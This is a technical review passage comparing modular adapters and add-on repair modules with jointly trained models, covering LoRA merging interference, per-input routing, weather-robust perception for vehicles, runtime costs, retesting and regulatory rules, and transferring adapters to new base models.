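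They trained four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, on general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and code, and merged them by simple addition. Merging reduced accuracy on the science questions from 92.3% to 32.2% with ordinary LoRA, and from 94.1% to 79.1% with HiP-LoRA. The average loss over six scores was 20.2 points for LoRA and 5.4 for HiP-LoRA.

HiP-LoRA clearly works better in this test, but the reason is less certain. Chen and Tan also tested an adapter that avoids the strongest directions completely, and it lost 9.2 points on average, more than the 7.8 lost by PiSSA, an existing method that starts training from those directions. Disturbing the strongest directions therefore can't be the only cause of interference. HiP-LoRA also has to be used from the start of training, so it can't repair existing adapters.

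### Orthogonal adapters

Another possible remedy for the interference term B₂A₂x is to make the adapters *orthogonal*, or at right angles to each other. This can mean two things. If the first task's inputs are at right angles to all the directions that the second adapter responds to, A₂x is zero and the unwanted term disappears. If only the two outputs, B₁A₁x and B₂A₂x, are at right angles, the layer still adds both. They no longer cancel each other directly, but later layers still receive a change that was absent during training for the first task.

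Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, used SDXL, a text-to-image model, to test the condition on outputs. They trained 30 adapters, each on a different object or animal, and combined them in pairs. To make the outputs orthogonal, they let only one of the two adapters, chosen at random, contribute to each number in a layer's output. As a control, they deleted half of each adapter's output at random without preventing overlap.

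Five participants compared the images and preferred plain addition to the orthogonal method in 81.3% of cases, mainly because its images looked better. The vote between the orthogonal method and the control, which differ only in orthogonality, was nearly even, at 52.7% to 47.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality brings little benefit by itself, and that some interactions between adapters may improve the image. The test used images instead of text, and both adapters were supposed to influence each image, whereas a toxicity patch and a bias patch should ideally not interfere with each other.

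The evidence for language models is mixed. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) presents OSRM, a method that sets up orthogonal subspaces before training and improved average results with several merging rules, on models including RoBERTa-large and Llama-3.2-3B. But in a 2026 comparison of 15 ways to combine adapters, OSRM came last, with an average score of 0.152 against 0.774 for the best method. That comparison may be unfair to OSRM, because the adapters had already been trained in the ordinary way.

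### Reading without writing

The method that came first in that comparison was READ, from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*. Instead of changing how adapters are trained, READ learns how to connect them. For an old adapter 1 and a new adapter 2, the combined update is

B₁(G₁₁A₁x + G₁₂A₂x) + B₂(G₂₁A₁x + G₂₂A₂x)

Each G is a small matrix. Plain addition sets G₁₁ and G₂₂ to the identity matrix and G₁₂ and G₂₁ to zero. READ keeps G₁₁ frozen and G₁₂ at zero, so what the new adapter reads can't change what the old one writes. It trains only G₂₁ and G₂₂.

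Based on the algebra of interference, this could help because a large A₁x probably means the input belongs to the old task. G₂₁ can then learn to cancel the new adapter's contribution on such inputs, somewhat like a router built into the weights. After training, engineers can add the whole update to W, so it doesn't slow the model down.

Li and colleagues added up to six adapters one at a time to two small language models, using four groups of tasks. In 24 of 32 complete sequences, READ beat the best of 14 other methods. On the SuperGLUE language tasks with Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged 0.783, compared with 0.605 for the strongest alternative. All eight losses were on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model kept its old skills but often didn't learn enough of the new one. Across all the tasks, 72 of the 92 additions they could judge met a standard set in advance. It required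 the new task to gain at least half of the available improvement, and the old tasks to lose no more than 2 points on average, with no single task losing more than 5.

Two details weaken the case for the read-only rule. The rule preserves only the old adapter's own term. The layer still adds the new adapter's term for every input, so the model's answers can change, although Li and colleagues argue that the rule preserves old skills by construction. Also, when they varied the direction of the connections and the form of the matrices, the average results of all six versions were within 0.017 of one another.

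READ's larger advantage may come from its training data. Each time READ adds an adapter, it trains on examples from the new task and all the old ones, while most competing methods merge finished adapters with little or no further training. A team that uses READ to add a bias patch after a toxicity patch therefore needs the toxicity data too, which violates the requirement that engineers can train each module alone.

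### Weighting adapters for each input

The remaining option is not to fix the combination at all. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, keep the adapters separate and choose among them for every input. They trained 260 adapters, each on a different language task. For a new input, the system runs the model once with all of them attached and measures how strongly each one responds in the last block:

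sᵢ = ‖BᵢAᵢh‖

Here h is the vector that enters the block for the last word of the input. The system keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores, divides each score by the sum of the 20 scores to get a weight, and adds up the adapters' outputs using those weights. This routing requires no training or labelled examples, so a team can add an adapter without changing the router.

Choosing the wrong adapter can make a model perform worse than it would with none. On school mathematics problems, the base model scored 3.8%. A mathematics adapter raised this to 14.6%, but a medical adapter lowered it to 2.4% and a creative-writing adapter to 1.4%. On medical questions and creative writing, adapters from the wrong field did not reduce performance.

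| Tasks | Base model | Best single adapter | Equal weights | Weights by response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Text from structured data | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Logical inference | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

*Average scores with Llama-3.1-8B, from Lee and colleagues. The scoring method differs between rows. "Best single adapter" means the one with the highest response.*

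Weighting adapters by response beat weighting them equally on all five groups of tasks, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, and never scored below the base model. Much of this protection probably comes from choosing relevant adapters and making their weights sum to one. A naive merge would apply all 20 adapters at full strength. With equal weights, each acts at only a twentieth of its strength, so even an unsuitable one can do little damage.

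These results show that a system can use many adapters without the losses of a naive merge, as long as it selects the ones that suit the input. That selection is hard for safety patches. The score measures how strongly an adapter responds, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a strong response doesn't guarantee relevance, especially for unfamiliar inputs. If a harmless-looking prompt is about to produce toxic text, a toxicity adapter might respond weakly and be left out when it is needed. Keeping it on permanently would avoid this, but would add its extra term to every other adapter's output.

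## Do separate modules beat one jointly trained model?

Most of the modules described so far beat an untouched base model, but a jointly trained model is harder to beat. In the drone study, for example, detectors trained partly on foggy images tracked drones through dense fog better than clear-weather detectors with a haze remover in front. Joint training also usually does better in studies that compare it directly with separate training.

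### What a fair test holds equal

Suppose a team has 400 labelled images for each of four conditions. It can train one model on all 1,600 images, or four experts on the 400 images for one condition each. The experts together have four times as many parameters as the single model, although only one expert processes any given image. Total training time is the same if every model makes the same number of passes through its own images, but the experts get four times as much training in total if every model trains for the same number of steps.

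The experts also need a router, but experimenters often replace it with the true condition label. This gives the experts information that a joint model has to work out from the image. The modules that Mason and colleagues tested had this advantage when they beat joint training on unseen combinations of corruptions.

An added module also makes the system larger, so a fair baseline is a base model enlarged by the same amount. The starting point matters too, because a module builds on a trained base model and an expert may not. None of the comparisons below controls for all of these factors.

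### Experts against joint models on ACDC

In 2021, *ACDC* trained four kinds of pixel-labelling network on its images of fog, night, rain and snow. For each kind of network, it trained one expert per condition on that condition's 400 images and one joint model on all 1,600.

| Network | Training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Experts | 63.6 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
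| RefineNet | Joint | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | Experts | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| DeepLabv2 | Joint | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Experts | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Joint | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | Experts | 70.8 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| HRNet | Joint | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

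*mIoU in per cent, from ACDC. "All" pools the test images from the four conditions, so it is not the average of the other columns.*

The joint model won 14 of the 16 comparisons on single conditions, by up to 6.1 points. The experts won only with DeepLabv2 at night, by 0.1 points, and with DeepLabv3+ in snow, by 0.9. For the "All" column, each image went to the expert for its true condition, which is equivalent to having a perfect router. The experts still lost with every network, despite having four times as many stored parameters.

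Joint training did not reduce accuracy in clear weather either. An HRNet trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2 on Cityscapes, compared with 80.4 for one trained on Cityscapes alone. On ACDC it scored 74.8, almost the same as the 75.0 of a model trained only on ACDC.

### The same test with newer networks

Leta and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with six small, fast networks, each fitted with their LiDSeg design. LiDSeg adds a second small network, the guidance encoder, which processes the same image alongside the pixel-labelling network. At three depths, the system adds the encoder's features g to the main network's features f:

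new f = f + λ · gate · g

Here λ is a learned strength, and the gate is a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, calculated from the features averaged over the whole image. During training on artificial fog, the encoder also feeds a decoder trained to reproduce the clear version of the image. This pushes the encoder towards features that persist despite the fog. The team discards the decoder after training.

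On Foggy Cityscapes, LiDSeg raised the BiSeNetV2 network's score in dense fog from 54.2 to 74.2. Leta and colleagues also widened a plain BiSeNetV2 to the same size as LiDSeg and trained it on the same foggy images. It reached only 56.9, so the extra parameters explain little of the gain. The task of reproducing the clear image matters more, since removing it lowered LiDSeg's average score over three fog densities from 75.4 to 66.7.

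LiDSeg allows a direct test of experts against joint training, although it is not a robustness module. Leta and colleagues started from the fog-trained system and trained one version on all four ACDC conditions and a separate expert on each. The joint version scored higher than the experts in every condition with every network, by margins from 0.6 points for SeaFormer-B in fog to 12.0 points for DDRNet at night.

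They also tested each expert on the other conditions. These are the results for PIDNet-L, the largest of the six networks:

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.8 | 40.3 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| Night | 46.5 | 51.5 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| Rain | 49.3 | 41.3 | 66.9 | 49.1 |
| Snow | 47.9 | 39.3 | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| All four | 76.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 | 73.8 |

*mIoU in per cent on ACDC's validation images, from Leta and colleagues.*

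### Shared structure or more data?

Leta and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage to structure that the conditions share. They measured the correlation between changes in an image's channels as the weather worsens, and found 0.86 for fog, 0.83 for rain and 0.81 for snow, but only about 0.50 for night. A network that learns to correct for one kind of weather should therefore be partly prepared for the others.

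This cannot be the whole explanation, because night has the least in common with the other conditions by this measure, yet joint training produced its largest single gain at night. Transfer between experts is also modest. With PIDNet-L, the rain expert scores 20.5 points lower in fog than the fog expert does, though the gap was only 3.5 points with DeepLabv3+ in the ACDC team's tests.

The images of all four conditions also show the same roads, so a joint model can learn about those roads from all 1,600 images, while each expert has only 400. Every DeepLabv3+ expert beat a model trained on Cityscapes in all four conditions. Even the fog expert scored 40.7 at night, against 25.0 for the Cityscapes model. Training on fog does little to prepare a network for darkness, so much of this gain probably came from learning Swiss streets and the camera that recorded them.

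In ACDC's tests with fewer labels, DeepLabv2 scored 47.1 after training on 100 labelled images, 49.3 after 200 and 55.3 after all 1,600. If each doubling of the data raises the score by the same amount, 400 images of mixed conditions would give about 51. The four experts, each trained on 400 images of its own condition, scored 54.9 together. This rough estimate suggests that an image of the right condition improves the score more than an image of a random condition, and that the joint model scores higher than the experts because it trains on four times as many images as each of them.

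One result does favor separate modules. *MeteoVerse* (2026) describes a system that generates video with a chosen kind of weather. The system scored 81.0 for matching the requested weather with separate rain, snow and fog experts inside the network, and 65.0 with a single shared expert. This advantage may not apply to detectors, because a generator has to make rain and snow look different, while a detector should find the same pedestrian in both.

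Limited data is a bigger problem for whole experts than for small modules. An expert has to learn what a bus looks like using only images from its own condition, while a fog module on a strong base model has to learn only what fog changes, and 400 images may be enough for that. However, fog images can't improve the night module, and neither fog nor night images can improve the frozen base model, so the system gives up gains like HRNet's on Cityscapes.

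The earlier results for small modules are mixed. Shaffee and Reda's adapters beat a network whose weights were all trained on every condition, while Song and colleagues' modules and DILAM did worse than joint training.

### Modules, fine-tuning or both

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, compared modules on a frozen base model with further training of the base model itself. Their modules help networks that process a video one frame at a time, whose output often flickers. Each module blends a feature with its own past:

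new zₜ = β · zₜ + (1 − β) · new zₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the feature's value in frame t. A small controller network compares the current frame with the previous one and sets β between 0 and 1 for each feature. When a snowflake crosses the view, a low β keeps the value from before the snowflake arrived. The version tested in bad weather can also use neighbouring positions, which helps when objects move.

Training reduces the error in each frame plus λ times the change between consecutive outputs. A large λ would reward the module for keeping its output the same from frame to frame. Dutson and colleagues prove that the correct output remains the best one as long as λ is below one half, and they used 0.2. Moving one frame's output a distance d away from the truth adds d to the error and reduces the combined differences from the two neighbouring frames by at most 2d. The λ term therefore falls by at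 most 2λd, which is less than d when λ is below one half.

The base model was NAFNet, a network that removes noise from images. The team added random noise and rendered rain or snow to ten computer-generated videos, then trained on eight and tested on the other two.

| What the team trained on bad weather | Rain: PSNR | Rain: change between frames | Snow: PSNR | Snow: change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
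| Nothing | 21.4 | 152 | 18.6 | 262 |
| Modules only | 28.6 | 58 | 31.3 | 59 |
| Base model only | 32.2 | 71 | 34.3 | 67 |
| Both together | 32.6 | 58 | 35.2 | 59 |

*PSNR is in decibels. Less change between frames means less flicker. From Dutson and colleagues.*

The modules alone gave a large improvement, but training the base model gave a PSNR 3.0 to 3.6 decibels higher, which corresponds to about half the mean squared error. Training both together gave the highest PSNR, and all variants used the same training settings. The modules produced steadier video, probably because they use information from earlier frames and the plain network doesn't. The team did not test the retrained base model in clear weather, so these figures don't show whether it got worse there, which is the main risk of retraining.

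### Repairing a frozen detector

In *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a repair for a detector that combines laser scans from two roadside sensors. A laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a cloud of points. Rain and snow remove some of these points and add false ones.

The team first deleted points only outside the labelled objects, in a pattern taken from bad weather. The detector then missed 72 of the 326 objects it had found before. Restoring the network's original features around the objects brought back 71 of the 72. Losing the points around an object can therefore disturb its features, even when the sensors still measure the object itself well.

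A real system has no undisturbed features to restore, so the repair works with the detector's output. In bad weather, the detector missed 432 cars. For 117 of them, it had produced an accurate box and then discarded it, usually because the confidence was too low. The repair has two parts:

- A small correction network reads the frozen detector's features and suggests changes to each car's box and confidence. It can shift a box by at most 0.5 m along each horizontal axis. It adds 0.47% to the number of parameters.
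- A ranking model estimates how accurate each original or corrected box is, using the laser points in and around it. The system then uses these estimates to adjust the confidence scores.

The repair leaves the detector's weights unchanged, and engineers can remove it. But it is a single repair for all weather, trained on rain, snow, freezing rain and clear days, and it affects only the detection of cars.

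Ma and colleagues compared it with three ways of training the whole detector further. Ordinary fine-tuning and RCP-Mix, an existing method for making detectors more robust, both start from the same detector. Robo3D-DIT trains two copies together, giving one only 60% of the laser points, and trains them to produce similar features.

| System | Rain | Snow | Freezing rain | All bad weather | Clear | Earlier detections kept | New detections |
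|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 45.8 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 230 | – |
| Added repair | 50.1 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 30.9 | 227 | 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 21.1 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 41.3 | 152 | 64 |
| RCP-Mix | 38.5 | 21.5 | 28.7 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 173 | 72 |
| Robo3D-DIT | 44.2 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 40.1 | 186 | 78 |

*The first five columns give average precision for cars, in per cent, with a required overlap of 0.7. The last two count correctly detected cars in bad weather. From Ma and colleagues; the new detections are calculated from their totals.*

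The repair had the best overall score in bad weather, but retraining did far better on clear days. The repair changed fewer of the original detector's results. It lost 3 of the 230 cars that the detector had found and added 19, while Robo3D-DIT lost 44 and added 78. Robo3D-DIT therefore found more cars in total, 264 against 246. It also scored higher in bad weather when the required overlap was 0.5, by 57.8 to 55.7.

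The training data probably favoured the repair in rain. The original detector was trained on 1,893 moments from three recordings, one each in rain, clear weather and snow. The further training used only 96 moments from six recordings. Fine-tuning made the detector worse in rain, which was in its original training data, but better in freezing rain, which was new. The clear-weather test also included a recording that the original detector had not been trained on, which may explain part of the large gain there. Each fully retrained detector came from a single run with fixed settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap in bad weather.

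Ma and colleagues also trained the repair without the weather used to test it. The overall score in bad weather was 29.7, compared with an average of 29.9 over three runs that included all the weather. Freezing rain was the strictest test because the original detector had not trained on it either, and the repair still raised the score from 22.5 to 26.8. The repair evidently learned something more general than the appearance of one kind of weather, which weakens the case for a separate repair per condition. The team did not run the same test with fine-tuning.

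The benefit can also depend on how the detections are scored. On a simulated benchmark with another detector, the repair raised average precision by 0.2 to 0.4 points when the team ranked all detections by confidence. The benchmark's own scoring program, which processes the frames in order, scored the same detections 2.8 to 4.0 points lower than the original detector's.

A team that can retrain its model can use both approaches. When Ma and colleagues added the repair at full strength to the detector trained with Robo3D-DIT, the detector's score rose from 29.1 to 31.7 in bad weather and from 40.1 to 42.6 in clear weather.

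### Where modules come out ahead

Modules have an advantage when there is little data for a new condition. Labelling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, so labelling 400 images of a new condition would take about 1,300 hours. DISC, the stored-statistics method from Mirza and colleagues, needs less than 1% of the images and no labels. It beat fine-tuning limited to one pass through the labelled images. It also averaged 59.7 mAP50 over four conditions, compared with 57.3 for separate detectors trained for one pass each.

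Joint training on labelled images of all four conditions reached 84.9 after one pass, so DISC has no advantage once a team has those labels. With unlimited training, the joint detector averaged 97.2 and the separate detectors 71.4. The 97.2 may be too high, since joint training averaged only 80.0 in the later DILAM study, which used the same kind of detector and also simulated weather on KITTI.

Combinations of conditions are one case where training data is scarce. Dutson and colleagues joined pairs of modules, each trained on a different kind of image damage, without any further training. The joined modules gave a higher PSNR than the plain network in 18 of 20 ordered pairs. To prevent interference, they had to stop the controllers from reading the network's features. They did not compare the pairs with a module trained on both kinds of damage, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost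 by training the modules separately.

A module is also the better choice when the base model is too large to retrain or its supplier doesn't allow retraining. Dutson and colleagues recommend training the base model and modules together for small and medium-sized models, and training only the modules when the base model is too expensive to train. In their weather test, training only the modules achieved about two-thirds of joint training's PSNR gain in rain and about three-quarters in snow.

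The remaining case is when the model's output in clear weather must not change at all. Joint training raised HRNet's average score on Cityscapes, but the ACDC team did not count negative flips, which are predictions that were right before the change and wrong after it. A frozen detector with its modules switched off cannot produce any. Ma and colleagues' repair would meet this requirement only if a router switched it off on clear days, and that would also give up the 4 points it gained in clear weather.

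## What do modules cost to run and maintain?

A team that adds a fog module avoids retraining its detector, but the module uses computing time on the vehicle, and engineers have to test it again when connected parts of the system change. A new base model can make the module useless or harmful.

### Computing time on a vehicle

A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers an image every 33 ms. To keep up, a detector and its modules must together process each image within that time.

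Stored normalisation statistics, like those in DISC, take up almost no memory, and they add no calculation because they replace numbers that the network already uses. A detector with 20,000 channels needs 40,000 numbers per condition, or 160 kilobytes at four bytes each. However, engineers often speed up a finished network by folding the normalisation into the neighbouring weights. They would then have to undo the folding or store a folded set of weights for each condition.

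Modules that calculate corrections inside the network take longer to run. *CD-Buffer* works best when it corrects features in all four stages of the network that computes them, but this may be too slow for time-critical uses. A lighter version that corrects only the first stage is less accurate.

Restoration networks usually require the most computation, because they process the whole image before the detector starts. *PhysDNet* (2026) compared several haze removers on near-infrared driving images with very dense artificial fog (50 m visibility). The fog lowered the score of a ready-made YOLOv8 detector from 14.3 to 8.6 mAP. The clear-weather score was already low because the detector had not been trained on this dataset.

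| Front end | Operations per image (billions) | Change in mAP |
|---|---|---|
| AOD-Net | 0.06 | −1.62 |
| PhysDNet, small | 2.2 | +1.91 |
| DehazeFormer-T | 2.7 | −0.72 |
| PhysDNet, medium | 8.6 | +3.05 |
| DEA-Net | 16.4 | +2.45 |
| PhysDNet, large | 19.0 | +3.12 |
| FFA-Net | 24.6 | +2.02 |

*An operation is one multiplication and one addition, counted for a 256 × 256 image. The last column compares cleaned with uncleaned foggy images. From PhysDNet.*

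The network that needs the least computation made detection worse, and the large PhysDNet gained only 0.07 points over the medium one for twice the computation. On a chip that draws less than 4 watts, the small, medium and large versions run at 99, 45 and 29 frames per second, or about 10, 22 and 34 ms per image. The large version would therefore use up the whole 33 ms before the detector started, unless the two ran on separate chips. Larger images take longer, and a full HD image has 32 times as many pixels as a 256 × 256 one. PhysDNet also needs depth measurements from a laser scanner.

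Restoration can be much faster when engineers design the network for the chip. *Decoder-Free Distillation for Quantized Image Restoration* (Sharif, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that calculates with 8-bit integers. It runs at 442 frames per second on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. It also raised a detector's score on low-light photographs by 16.3 mAP.

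Another way to save time is to skip the front end when the air is clear. *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End* (Kang, Garg and Bharadwaj, 2026) tests this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, using a system that traces the edges of objects in smoke. A 10 ms check estimates the haze, and the 470 ms dehazer runs only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This cut the mean time per frame from 569 to 321 ms. The accuracy score was 0.675, compared with 0.664 for always dehazing and 0.630 for never dehazing. Skipping clear frames was more accurate than always dehazing because the dehazer removed real detail from them.

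If p is the share of frames that trigger the module, the mean time is

mean time = base model + check + p · module

Here the rest of the system takes about 99 ms, so the dehazer must have run on about 45% of the frames. If only 5% of frames were smoky, the mean time per frame would fall to 133 ms, but a smoky frame would still take 579 ms, slightly longer than without the check. A low average is not enough for braking, because a car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 8 m in that time.

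### A fast detector and a slow one

Khairy and Elias (2026), in *CADENet*, propose running two detectors at once, so that the vehicle never has to wait for the front end. CADENet has three parallel processes:

- The fast process runs a small detector on the raw image in about 23 ms.
- The slow process estimates the weather, filters the image accordingly and runs a larger detector, which takes 90 to 160 ms in total. By then the camera has recorded three to five more frames, so a tracker shifts the resulting boxes to where the objects should be now and adds them to the current ones.
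- The background process uses CLIP, which compares images with text, to identify the weather. Adding a new type of weather requires only a new description.

The filters need no training, and engineers can replace any of them without retraining a detector. Filtering adds no delay when the fast detector finds a pedestrian, but the system detects a pedestrian who is visible only in the filtered image up to 0.16 seconds late. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 2 m in that time.

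Khairy and Elias measured the effect of the filters on 1,327 real images from DAWN. They used the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct boxes divided by the number of boxes drawn plus the number of labelled objects.

| Weather | F1, raw | F1, filtered | Images improved | Images made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.750 | 0.773 | 59 | 42 |
| Rain | 0.732 | 0.736 | 47 | 51 |
| Sand | 0.716 | 0.716 | 72 | 81 |
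| Fog | 0.699 | 0.692 | 156 | 174 |
| All | 0.716 | 0.717 | 334 | 348 |

*From Khairy and Elias. The remaining 645 images changed by less than 0.01.*

Only snow shows a noticeable gain. Overall, the filters helped the detector find 101 more labelled objects, about 1% of the total, but added 199 false alarms. Khairy and Elias argue that some of these false alarms are real objects that the people labelling the raw images could not see, so they treat recall, the share of labelled objects found, as the main result. The labelling problem is real, but recall also tends to rise when a detector draws more boxes. Lowering the confidence threshold might have had the same effect, but they did not test this.

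Even these gains were measured with perfect routing, because each image received the filter for its true weather label. CADENet's quick weather estimate was right for only 8.7% of the foggy test images. CLIP is meant to correct such mistakes, but the paper does not report its accuracy on these images.

The test also left out CADENet's main idea. It used still images, ran the steps one after another, and applied the same large detector to the raw and filtered versions. It therefore doesn't show how well the late boxes fit a moving scene, or whether the fast detector stays fast while the slow one uses the same graphics processor.

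### Many adapters on one language model

Companies that serve many LoRA adapters usually keep them separate, although merging them into the base model's weights would avoid the extra computation. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives two reasons. Merging creates a different model for each adapter, so a server can no longer process requests for different adapters together. Merging can also erase small changes if the base model stores its weights at low precision. If the stored values go up in steps of 0.1, adding 0.03 to 0.5 gives 0.53, which rounds back to 0.5.

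The faster the base model runs, the larger the percentage delay a separate adapter adds. Tran and Yu found that one adapter added 16% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage rises because lower precision speeds up the base model's calculations but not the adapter's. Their software avoids much of the delay by running part of the adapter's calculation at the same time as the base model's. On an H100 processor, this cut the adapter's time in one layer from 53 to 12 microseconds, compared with about 120 for the base model.

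Text generation also slows as more adapters are used at once. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) processed 256 requests together and increased the number of adapters among them from 8 to 128. The time for each generation step rose from 22 to 49 ms with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36 to 80 ms with a 7-billion-parameter one. This is partly because standard software reserves enough capacity for each adapter to handle all 256 requests. Their system reserves less and switches adapters off partway through an answer. It handled up to three times as many requests per second, with an average relative accuracy loss of 2.9%. Switching off a safety patch this way would be unsafe, because harmful text can appear late in an answer.

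Loading an adapter into memory also takes time. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes a commercial image generator whose requests took 23.6 seconds on average without an adapter and 39.2 seconds with one, including about 4.4 seconds for loading. A vehicle with a few weather adapters could avoid the loading delay by keeping them all in memory.

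### What to test again after a change

Suppose the street-scene detector has separate modules for rain, fog and night, each fully on or fully off. A router selects which modules to turn on, based only on the camera image. There are eight configurations, from no module to all three.

| What changes | Accuracy tests to repeat | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fog module | Fog; rain and fog; fog and night; all three | No module; rain; night; rain and night |
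| Router | The whole system on a realistic mix of images | All eight configurations, each tested with the router bypassed |
| New snow module added | The eight new configurations that include snow, and the router | The eight old configurations |
| Base model | All eight configurations, and the router if it uses the base model's features | None, except the router's if it is independent |

Replacing the fog module doesn't change the outputs of the four configurations without it. The whole system's score can change, but only because of images for which the router turns on the fog module, including any clear images it misclassifies as foggy. Engineers can rerun those images and keep the old results for the rest. A retrained detector would need new tests in every kind of weather.

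These savings depend on the fog module being completely off, but many routers blend modules. In the earlier example with sigmoid weights, each module still had a weight of 0.12 on a clear day, so a new fog module would change the output for every image. Engineers can prevent this by setting small weights to exactly zero. If a router makes the weights sum to one and sets them by measuring how strongly each adapter responds, as Lee and colleagues' router does, changing one adapter can also change the weights of the others.

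Tests need to cover memory use and running time as well as accuracy, because a larger fog module may leave too little of either resource for the rest of the system, even if every other output is correct. Replacing one of n modules means retesting the half of the 2ⁿ configurations that include it. That number doubles with each added module, from 4 for three modules to 32 for six.

### What official rules require

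*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers updates to AI in medical devices that a manufacturer plans in advance. It doesn't cover cars. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

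The guidance recommends comparing the device with and without each change. The manufacturer should also explain how the changes affect one another and describe their combined effect, so testing a new module on its own would not be enough.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

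Neither text exempts a change just because it affects only one module. A modular design may make changes easier to describe and test in advance, but an unplanned fog module could still be a substantial modification under the Act, even if it leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

### Moving adapters to a new base model

An adapter corrects the features of one base model, so it may no longer correct them properly after developers train that model further. A new generation of the model may also have different layers, in which case developers cannot load the old adapter.

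In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured both problems using language models small enough for a phone. They trained personal adapters to tag films as a particular user would, choosing from 15 tags. In one test, the new version of the base model had the same architecture but different weights. Copying the old adapters to it lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. Accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 users.

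One remedy is to use the old adapter as a starting point for further training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, begin with

α · (change in the base model) + β · (old adapter)

ReLoRA first converts the change in the base model to the same form as an adapter. It then tries 20 pairs of α and β on a small set of labelled examples, keeps the best pair and trains the result further.

In a test with an updated LLaMA 3.1 model, setting both numbers to 1 gave 35.6% accuracy on sorting news posts by topic and 52.4% on exam questions. Better values raised these scores to 77.2% and 73.4% before any further training. The first two scores may exaggerate the harm of reusing an adapter. The paper describes adding the combination to the updated base model, which already contains the change, so α = 1 would apply that change twice.

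After further training, ReLoRA averaged 89.9% over six tasks, compared with 89.2% when training started from the old adapter and 88.8% when it started from scratch. Its main benefit is therefore speed. On a test of logical relations between sentences, it reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours from scratch. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at 4 hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours for every update. However, ReLoRA needs labelled data for every task, and the tests covered only mild updates, which the team simulated by training the base model a little further. Without adapters, the updated model averaged 29.8% on the six tasks, compared with 29.6% for the original.

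*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) moves adapters between different model families without data or training. It finds the strongest directions in the old and new models' weight matrices, matches them with a linear map, and uses the result to convert the adapter. The conversion takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

Xia and colleagues report that converted adapters improved accuracy by an average of 0.85% in relative terms, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained on the new model. But the 16 results they list, for four models on four tasks, average 0.67% for converted adapters and 1.3% for trained ones, so conversion kept about half of the gain. Most of the gain it kept came from two results on one set of science questions. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, training an adapter raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy by 7.7%, while the converted adapter raised it by 0.2%.

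Heirloom transfers the old system's behaviour instead of its weights. The phone runs the old base model with the personal adapter on stored film descriptions and records the probability they assign to each tag. It then unloads the old model and trains an adapter for the new one to give the same probabilities. This training does not need the user's original tags.

| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5 to Phi-4 | Qwen3-4B, same architecture |
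|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base model, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| New base model, general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| New base model, old adapter copied | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| New base model, Heirloom | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| New base model, retrained with labels | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 58.3 |

*Accuracy on film tags in per cent, from Chen and colleagues.*

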